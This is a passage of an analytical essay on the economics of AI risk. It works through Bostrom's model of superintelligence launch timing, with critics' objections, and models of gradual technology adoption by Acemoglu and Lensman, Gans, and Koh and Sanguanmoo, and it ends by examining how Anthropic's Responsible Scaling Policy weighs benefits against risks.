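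Jones went on leave from Stanford in 2026 to join The Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) reports that some industry observers worry that corporate backing can distort research. This concern applies more to Jones's later growth forecasts than to his two models, which he developed before the move and whose arithmetic anyone can check.

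### What the investors stand to lose

In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) considers a different argument against caution, that the United States has bet too much on AI to slow its development. He replies that people should become more comfortable with losing the bet. He estimates that the money invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI would run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Five days earlier, in *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, he had argued that the ordinary tools of economics could improve the debate about AI safety.

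Jones's figures for the loss are plausible. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people would be worth $80 quadrillion, so a 0.1% risk of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 trillion. The $10 million value is based on American incomes and is too high for much of the world, but even a tenth of it would give an expected loss of $8 trillion.

Wolfers is right that investors' losses should carry little weight in deciding whether to slow AI down. Money already spent on data centres is gone whatever governments decide, and the loss from slowing down is the future benefit that people would give up or receive later. He believes this benefit could be enormous, including longer and healthier lives and much less drudgery, so the small size of the investors' bet doesn't show that slowing down is worthwhile.

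Wolfers also warns that in an unregulated market, most of the gains would go to the owners of the scarce resources that AI needs. Under Jones's stopping rule, such unequal gains could divide people who agree about the danger. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption and logarithmic utility, and faces a 1% yearly extinction risk. People whose consumption would grow by 20% a year would want to use AI for 70 years, while those with 5% growth would never want to start.

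## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's models, longer lives justify far more risk than extra consumption does. Bostrom bases his whole case on longer lives. He compares the years of life that people alive now could gain from superintelligence with the years they would lose if it killed everyone. He first considers a choice between launching now and never launching, and then asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research.

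### Now or never

Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk m, average remaining life is 1/m years, or about 1,400 years in this case.

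Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of extinction p satisfies

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

This is the break-even formula from the first section, with V₀ = q₀/m₀ and V₁ = q₁/m₁. If quality stays the same, the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the break-even risk falls to 33%, or to 67% if life also becomes twice as good. Even a gain of 20 years would be about ten times the rise in American life expectancy since 2000.

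### If the extra years are fewer, later or less certain

The 97% figure gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% in his later models, but not in the choice between now and never. The table applies that rate to this choice. All its figures except the undiscounted 97% and 33% are new calculations, which use 1/(m + ρ) as the value of the rest of a person's life, where m is a constant death rate and ρ is the discount rate.

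| What a successful launch brings | Break-even risk without discounting | Break-even risk at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, starting at once | 97% | 44% |
| 700 years, starting at once | 94% | 43% |
| 60 years, starting at once | 33% | 15% |
| Mortality falls to the 1,400-year level after 20 years | 95% | 21% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years | 77% | 7% |
| A 10% chance that mortality falls to that level after 20 years | 67% | 3% |

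At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years that people already expect are worth 18 years at full weight, and 1,400 years are worth only 33, which is less than double. Whether people would live for 700 years or 14,000 therefore hardly matters, while how soon the treatments arrive and how likely they are still matter a great deal. Superintelligence might shorten the usual 20-year lag between a discovery and a treatment.

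These figures keep Bostrom's assumption that the same share of people die every year. Under that assumption, 39% of people now alive would die within 20 years, but the true share is about one in seven. If the death rate instead rises with age, and the average remaining life is still 40 years, the break-even risk at 3% is about 33% when rejuvenation comes at once and 27% when it takes 20 years. The lag matters less than it does in the table because more people would survive it. But even 33% is about a third of the original 97%.

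### How long to wait

In the timing model, safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed share each year, and people keep dying until the launch. The table shows the wait that gives people now alive the most years of life, without discounting. Its entries come from Bostrom's paper, except the 31 years, which he lists as 14.3. A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

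| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

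In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait before launching superintelligence is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. The wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk.

Simple arithmetic explains the 10% row. At a risk of 20%, another year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and since 80% of them would have survived the launch, that also costs about two points. The gain and the loss cancel. The exact rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to

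(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, 0.105 for a 10% yearly cut. This gives 18.6%, so a planner who starts at 20% waits only eight months and then accepts a chance of nearly one in five that everyone dies.

The size of the benefit has little effect on this threshold unless the benefit is much smaller. The threshold is 18.1% if people would live for 700 years instead of 1,400, 19.2% if they would never die, and 6.4% if they would live for 60 years. As in the first section's comparison of launching now with launching later, an enormous benefit is only a weak reason to launch sooner. Even with a 3% discount rate and infinitely good life after the launch, the threshold cannot exceed 34% when research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

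### The deaths that occur while waiting

The threshold depends much more on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate at which people would live another 40 years on average. With 8.2 billion people, that would be about 560,000 deaths a day, but he puts the real number at 170,000, or about 0.76% a year. The model therefore overstates the rate of deaths during the wait by more than three times.

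The two rates differ because deaths are concentrated in old age. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay. (Using 0.76% throughout would be wrong too, since it implies that people have 132 years left.)

The following figures are new calculations with the timing formula. They use 0.76% for deaths before the launch and leave everything else unchanged:

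- If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best falls from about 19% to 6%.
- With a 20% risk and the same research, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years.
- With a 50% risk, it rises from 9.4 years to 20.
- With a 5% risk and research that halves the risk every year, it rises from 7 months to 2.4 years.

The longer waits are slightly exaggerated because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. With a death rate of 1% a year, the 11-year wait falls to about nine years. This correction is still larger than the effect of almost any change to the forecast benefit.

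### Discounting, better lives and extra years that matter less

Bostrom adds three refinements cumulatively. The table shows their effect when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. It uses his figures and his death rate of 2.5%.

| Version of the model | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
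| And life twice as good after launch | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait if life after launch is not much better, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that make success so valuable but barely reduces the weight of dying at launch. If life after launch is sufficiently better, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. At a risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

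The last refinement accounts for most people's unwillingness to stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which makes twice as many years worth about 1.7 times as much. This is much lower than the curvature of 2 that Jones tried for consumption. Bostrom takes the figure from health economics, where researchers have studied how people value lives of ordinary length, but nobody knows how people would value centuries of extra life.

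With all three refinements, someone facing a 50% risk would launch once the risk had fallen to 20.6%. Correcting the death rate still matters, but less than before, because part of the reason not to wait is now impatience for a better life. If extra years do not diminish in value, using a death rate of 0.76% lengthens the wait from zero to 2.4 years at a 20% risk and from 6.7 to 11 years at a 50% risk.

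### Hurry, then pause

Safety research may go faster once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from the pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year for the next twelve, then much more slowly. A risk of 50% at the start of the pause would fall to about 26% after 1.3 years.

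If the system already exists, the best pause in one typical scenario is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. If it is ten years away and the planner can speed up its development, the best plan for an initial risk of 20% follows Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The planner builds the system immediately, pauses for 1.3 years and launches it 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

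Hurrying means missing the safety research that would have happened in those ten years. In this scenario, launch comes nine years earlier, but the risk at launch rises from about 8% to about 10%. The advice depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes will make up most of the lost research during the pause. He gives good reasons to expect a burst but no data on its size. Without it, a planner who hurried would have a dangerous system years earlier and would have gained little by hurrying.

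A pause of 1.3 years would also be hard to arrange. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer spend its own lead on a pause, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months. A longer pause would need government action or an agreement between rivals, and he warns that such a pause could push development into secret programmes, last indefinitely or create a dangerous enforcement system. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause and make progress more explosive afterwards.

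Testing can make a pause more useful by showing when to end it. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests help a little. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cut the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. The largest gain in any scenario is 3.6% of total value, which is achieved only if decision-makers act on bad results.

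### Old and young, poor and rich

People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safe one. Bostrom concludes that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier than his other models imply, though he does not calculate by how much.

Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so further years add little. On that view, the young have the strongest claim, and a risky launch threatens their chance of reaching 70. He replies that old age seems unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

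Bostrom's argument about old people works only if rejuvenation treatments arrive quickly, because few 80-year-olds would live to receive treatments that were 20 years away. His argument about poor people has the same problem if the treatments reach their countries last.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this paper's push for faster AI abhorrent. He objects that it counts only people alive today and only their wellbeing, and that it never mentions consent, which he would want from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He is also troubled that the models sometimes favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk. The basic timing model favours such a launch only if safety research achieves almost nothing, so that the only alternative is to die of something else. Under ordinary assumptions, however, the same model still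 favours launching at risks of nearly 20%, which most people would also find alarming.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without having to defend it. Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that he regards it as one part of a fuller ethics and thinks it is worth studying separately. The paper states that its analysis supports no particular policy. But it also states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery rather than Russian roulette, so Häggström's complaint has some merit.

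Several LessWrong readers argued that Bostrom's paper misrepresents even the people whose interests it counts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and life to remain understandable. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel. He added that AI might explain the world better than anyone can now. He conceded that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he has not written.

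Even a weak wish to protect future generations can greatly change how long people would choose to wait. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for this purpose. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. This would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction from 19% to about 6%.

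Another reader imagined earlier generations, who also faced certain death, using the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on very slim chances of escaping it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model favours a gamble only when it raises life expectancy, and gambling on most earlier promises of immortality would not have done so. But it does show how much the model's recommendation depends on the forecast.

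One of Bostrom's supporters wrote that policy should usually serve the billions of people alive now or soon to be born, and should not neglect them because of speculation about the next million years. Another doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. The participants did regard it as uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Bostrom himself observed that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. His critics replied that governments also plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about the future is very different from not caring whether there is one.

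The models assume that everyone gets the longer life, but the distribution of the gains also matters. A reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires benefited. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, enough to justify a risk of about 1 in 80,000. If a tenth of the world's people got the treatments, the average would rise to 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%, although nine in ten people would bear that risk without getting the treatments. Bostrom discusses how age and poverty affect the best launch date but leaves the wider question of distribution outside his paper.

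A related objection starts from Bostrom's remark that the risk in the formula can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. By that calculation, it would be worth killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. The example still shows why a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a risk.

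Some readers thought the paper considered too few outcomes. If a badly controlled AI, or the people who controlled it, kept everyone else in permanent servitude, the result could be worse than death. With a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk is 44% if the catastrophe means death, but 28% if it means a life as bad as ordinary life is good. Bostrom notes, by contrast, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable chance of losing control.

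Others asked why medicine could not extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if it did, a longer wait would be worthwhile. If deaths before the launch fell to the level he expects afterwards, the best pause in one scenario with a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. He models safety research in detail but doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the now-or-never figure at a 3% discount rate would also fall from 44% to 28%. Better medicine is therefore both a benefit in itself and a way to make AI safer, because it makes a longer pause worthwhile.

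### If future generations count

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument instead favors accepting long delays to reduce existential risk. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he observed that every year that humanity delays settling space wastes energy that could have supported vast numbers of lives. But because the stars will last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

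The timing formula shows the same contrast in a less extreme form. On the impersonal view, individual deaths during the wait matter little compared with the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, that superintelligence would remove them, and that safety research cuts AI risk by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then when AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%. If AI risk starts at 20%, that means waiting 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

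The wait would be shorter if the other dangers were greater, and would be about eight years if they posed a yearly risk of 1%. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if AI is a large part of it and to raise it if other dangers are larger. War or a build-up of unused computing power during the delay could also make AI more dangerous.

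The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether faster progress benefits the long-term future. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) supposes that humanity reaches every future stage one year sooner. Whether this is good depends on how humanity ends. Suppose a year is worth 100 units to the world now and 1,000 at the most advanced stage. If a natural disaster ends humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress replaces a year worth 100 with an extra year worth 1,000, a gain of 900. If technology causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses the year worth 100 without gaining another.

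Since nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, Ord thinks the usual long-term case for faster progress is weak. He would rather change the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing protective ones before dangerous ones. His argument does not reduce the benefit to people now alive, some of whom could be saved by a treatment that comes a year sooner. But for anyone who also counts future generations, an early launch is justified only if it makes humanity's future safer or better, not if it merely brings that future sooner.

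## Acemoglu and Lensman's model of slow adoption

Bostrom's planner waits so that research can make superintelligence safer. A government might also wait to learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by the French economist Claude Henry showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues this kind of waiting. A government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it cannot restore a flooded valley after learning that a valuable plant grew there.

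Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but adopting it has a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 100. Adopting it now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0. If people will learn after one period whether it is safe, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because they will then adopt it only if it is safe. An analyst who overlooked this future information would see no point in waiting, since adopting in the second period without it is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.

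If forecasters predict a benefit of 20 per period, adopting now appears to be worth 20 and waiting only 16. Adopting now looks better than waiting once the predicted benefit exceeds about 16.7. If the true benefit is 11, a forecast as inflated as the average one for rail would put it at 16.7. A government that believed any higher forecast would adopt at once, for an expected gain of 2 instead of the 8.8 it would get by waiting.

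The chance to learn also lowers the break-even risk. With a benefit of 10, adopting now is better than never adopting if the chance of the loss is below 20%, but it is better than waiting only if that chance is below 11%. If the true benefit is 5, those limits fall to 10% and about 5%.

A forecast of enormous later benefits is only a weak reason to hurry, as in Bostrom's timing model. If the second period brought 1,000 instead of 10, provided the technology was safe, adopting now would be worth 10 + 800 − 20 = 790, and waiting would be worth 800.

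Arrow and Fisher did not claim that waiting is always right. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann defended them against a critic who had confused the value of learning with the net advantage of waiting. If the benefit is 20, learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 16, but adopting now is still better.

### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which people find harmful uses for it, such as spreading disinformation or attacking computer networks. A disaster damages every sector using the technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, on the assumption that a more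 capable system does more harm when misused.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one slightly lowers the probability that one is coming. It falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

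A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output is worth more than the risk of being locked in to it. Half the sectors that adopt it could not abandon it after a disaster, so each adopter initially faces a 0.5% yearly risk (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of lasting damage worth one to five times its output. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and the others follow as the danger seems to fall.

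Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The other dates in the table are new calculations using their formula. The 0.07 column uses Acemoglu's forecast of AI's yearly effect on productivity.

| Years until | 0.07 extra points | 0.6 extra points | 1.8 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
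| The first sector should adopt | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Half of the sectors should have adopted | 62 | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors should have adopted | 70 | 43 | 59 |
| All sectors have adopted, if firms decide | 57 | 31 | 40 |

A technology that adds almost nothing to growth is not worth much risk, so adoption starts late. One that adds 1.8 percentage points is worth trying early in the safest sectors but should take longer to reach the most dangerous ones. If the forecast was 1.8 points but the true figure was 0.6, and nobody corrected the error, the first sectors would adopt nine years too early and the last sixteen years too late.

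Faster growth can justify slower adoption partly because the possible damage grows too. If doubling the benefit to 20 in the two-period example also doubles the possible loss to 200, adopting now is worth 40 − 40, or 0, and waiting is worth 16. The advantage of waiting therefore doubles, whereas doubling the benefit with a fixed loss removed it.

Faster growth also reduces the share of the benefit lost to delay, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman discount at 4% a year. At that rate, the first ten years account for about 13% of the new technology's total discounted output if its productivity grows by 2.6% a year, but 2% if it grows by 3.8%.

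The argument for slowing down a more promising technology works only if growth is close to the discount rate and the potential damage is large and grows with productivity. At a discount rate of 5%, a technology that adds 1.8 percentage points to growth would be fully adopted in about 32 years, sooner than the 36 years for one that adds 0.6. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

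The model is also a poor fit for extinction risk. It assumes that only the sectors using the technology suffer damage, so a society that has adopted it in a tenth of its economy can rely on the rest. An AI system capable of killing everyone might do so from a single laboratory, before any other business had adopted it.

### Why firms adopt too fast

Firms receive the extra output but bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a firm whose technology could do damage worth four times its output takes only half of that damage into account. The last row of the table shows that firms left to themselves would complete adoption 12 to 19 years too soon.

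One remedy is a tax equal to the expected damage that a firm ignores. With 0.6 extra percentage points of growth, the tax on the firm just described would start at about 71% of the technology's output and fall to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. Each sector would need its own rate, which requires detailed knowledge of possible harms.

A single tax rate for all sectors slows adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. Disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting less dangerous sectors use the technology and barring the others until a set date. They regard the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses, as a similar approach.

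*Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that regulators need to know how bad a disaster would be, and asks what happens if they greatly overestimate it. In the two-period example, a regulator who expects a loss of 100 when the true figure is 50 will wait and gain 8 instead of 10. A regulator who expects a benefit of 20 when it is really 10 will adopt and gain 0 instead of 8. Overestimating the benefit therefore reduces the gain more than overestimating the loss does, although other numbers could reverse this.

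### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". Lab learning works reasonably well for drugs and building materials, but Gans thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a laboratory test of a social media algorithm may show nothing wrong, even though the algorithm would change behavior once millions of people used it.

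In his model, a planner decides how much AI to adopt in the first of two periods, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but has a 40% chance of also doing damage worth 30 in each. Without learning, adoption loses 2 per period on average (a benefit of 10 minus expected damage of 12), so the planner should refuse. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then withdraw it, adoption still loses 2 on average in that period, but the 60% chance of a safe second period adds 6. The planner should then adopt AI at once, for an expected gain of 4.

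Gans reaches a more cautious conclusion when adoption is irreversible. A planner who expects AI to be worthwhile should then adopt it more slowly than if learning were impossible, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. A moderately pessimistic planner should sometimes adopt a little to learn.

Environmental economists had the same argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They thought most uncertainty about environmental damage could similarly be studied without doing the damage. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Before releasing a system, a company can test whether it will help someone design a weapon, but cannot learn much about its effect on schools.

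If people can learn only through use, waiting in the original two-period example has no value. The government knows no more after an idle period than before, so it should adopt now or never. At a forecast benefit of 10, adopting now and never adopting are both worth 0. Any higher forecast favours adoption, so the threshold falls from 16.7 to 10. Learning through use does not make adoption safer, because the loss is permanent by the time the harm appears.

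A small trial can restore most of the value of waiting. Suppose the government tries the technology on a tenth of the economy in the first period and can withdraw it afterwards. The trial then brings a benefit of 1 and a 20% chance of losing 10. If it reveals whether the technology is harmful, the trial is worth 1 − 2 + 8 = 7, compared with 8 if the government could learn this without a trial.

That result depends on two conditions:

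- **The harm must stay small when the trial is small.** If even a limited trial could cause the full loss of 100, it would be worth 1 − 20 + 8, or −11, and refusing the technology would be better.
- **The trial must usually detect the danger.** If a full launch after a misleadingly good result would still risk the loss of 100, the trial is worthwhile only if it catches a dangerous technology at least 61% of the time.

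Gans's formal model gives little support to small trials of a reversible technology. It assumes that a trial covering a tenth of the economy has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing harm, which makes full adoption or none the best choice. Yet Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. His advice makes sense if a small amount of use provides a lot of information. Fisher and Hanemann had already pointed out that the case for limited development depends on how quickly additional use stops providing new information.

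Finding a harm is useful only if people can do something about it. Gans recommends investing in cybersecurity and social support in advance, and funding several AI designs so that society can switch if one proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs helped to fix the choice of reactor before engineers had properly explored alternatives that might have been safer. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans also finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Neither approach would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to switch designs or collect damages.

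### When caution is hard to undo

Precautions can be irreversible too. If a government makes power companies install expensive filters and later learns that the pollution was fairly harmless, the money is already spent. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and would prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, but waiting is slightly better because in ten years the government will learn whether the damage per ton of pollution is half or one and a half times as large as expected. Compared with waiting, acting now adds $1.33 billion to expected spending and prevents only $1.24 billion of extra damage.

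If the pollution disappeared half as fast, acting now would prevent $1.49 billion of extra damage and would be the better choice. With Pindyck's original figures, acting now would also be better if repealing the policy could recover more than about three quarters of its cost. A precaution therefore needs less evidence of danger to justify it if governments can reverse it cheaply.

A country that slows down its AI companies might lose its lead to a rival and never regain it. Gan models this danger as a limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay on top of 18 months of development at full speed. In the same scenario, keeping the risk within the proposed limit requires at least 17 months of safety research, even with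 all the laboratory's computing power. If the research were half as productive as assumed, it would take about 34 months, and the country would have to exceed either the risk limit or the permitted delay.

A temporary ban may also outlast the reason for it. *Radical Optionality* warns that acting too early can lock in badly designed rules, while acting too late may leave no chance to govern the technology. If the benefit in the two-period example is 15, adopting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 12. A one-in-six chance that the ban would stay in force after the technology proved safe would eliminate the advantage of waiting. The deaths that Bostrom counts during a delay are also irreversible, even if the technology later proves safe.

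### A limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. A company can learn by waiting or by expanding a technology, but expansion is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

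A cap works well because a company with these incentives wants to go faster than society would like. If it stays below the cap, it probably has private reasons for caution, and society benefits from the slower pace. The regulator can set the cap without knowing what the company has learned, but it needs its own estimates of the benefits and harms, so an inflated benefit forecast will make the cap too loose.

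Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was, in hindsight, premature. By mid-2026, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and people had learned a great deal from developing them. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about a danger that is slow to appear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three such years would lower the probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 18%.

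## How Anthropic's scaling policy weighs benefits against risk

A regulator would have to set a cap like Koh and Sanguanmoo's. No American regulator does this for AI, so companies decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to build and release. Anthropic published the first rules for this decision in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Since February 2026, those rules have required the company to weigh benefits against risks.

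### From a limit on risk to a comparison

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise made no exception for models that would do a great deal of good. However, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

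Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Some safeguards remain compulsory, such as filters that stop people using its models to make biological weapons. But the policy sets no maximum risk or minimum benefit and prescribes no method for comparing the two.

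Anthropic must say more about the benefits of keeping its models or building stronger ones if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and defends its own work partly by arguing that its models add little to that risk. It must then also compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve a Risk Report. When this argument plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve it too.

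Later versions changed little on this point. According to the version history on Anthropic's website (2026), an April update clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and another let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps the wording on benefits and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no rule requires it.

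### Benefits in the Risk Reports

The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covered four dangers: sabotage by AI systems, automated research that moves too fast to control, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and new kinds of these weapons. Anthropic rated the first three risks "very low" (two of them "not negligible") and the risk from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things, which the table lists.

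| Benefit | Examples | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering AI towards especially useful work | Discounts for charities, tools for biologists | Discounts of 70% to 75%; over 10,000 scientists used its research tools in 28 days |
| Making safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy | Training methods, filters against misuse | None |
| Informing governments and the public | Published tests of its own models, advice on new laws | None |

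The number of users is a poor measure of benefit, because each scientist might have saved a month or five minutes. If all 10,000 save an hour a week and an hour is worth $50, the benefit is about $25 million a year. Jones's figures imply that the lives of everyone on Earth are worth $80 quadrillion, so this benefit would justify a yearly extinction risk of about one in three billion. Including Anthropic's other customers would raise the benefit enormously, but Anthropic didn't try to estimate the total.

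Safety practices and public information are valuable mainly because they make AI less dangerous, so they belong on the risk side of the comparison. If Anthropic argues that its presence lowers the total risk because rivals copy its methods, it cannot also count those methods as a benefit that justifies the remaining risk.

Anthropic chose its baseline more carefully, counting only the benefits it adds beyond what the rest of the industry would provide. Gryphon similarly counted only the benefits of gain-of-function research that safer methods could not provide. Anthropic's baseline leaves out most of the growth and longer life that people hope to get from AI, because other companies would supply much of it. Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade therefore does little to help Anthropic pass the test.

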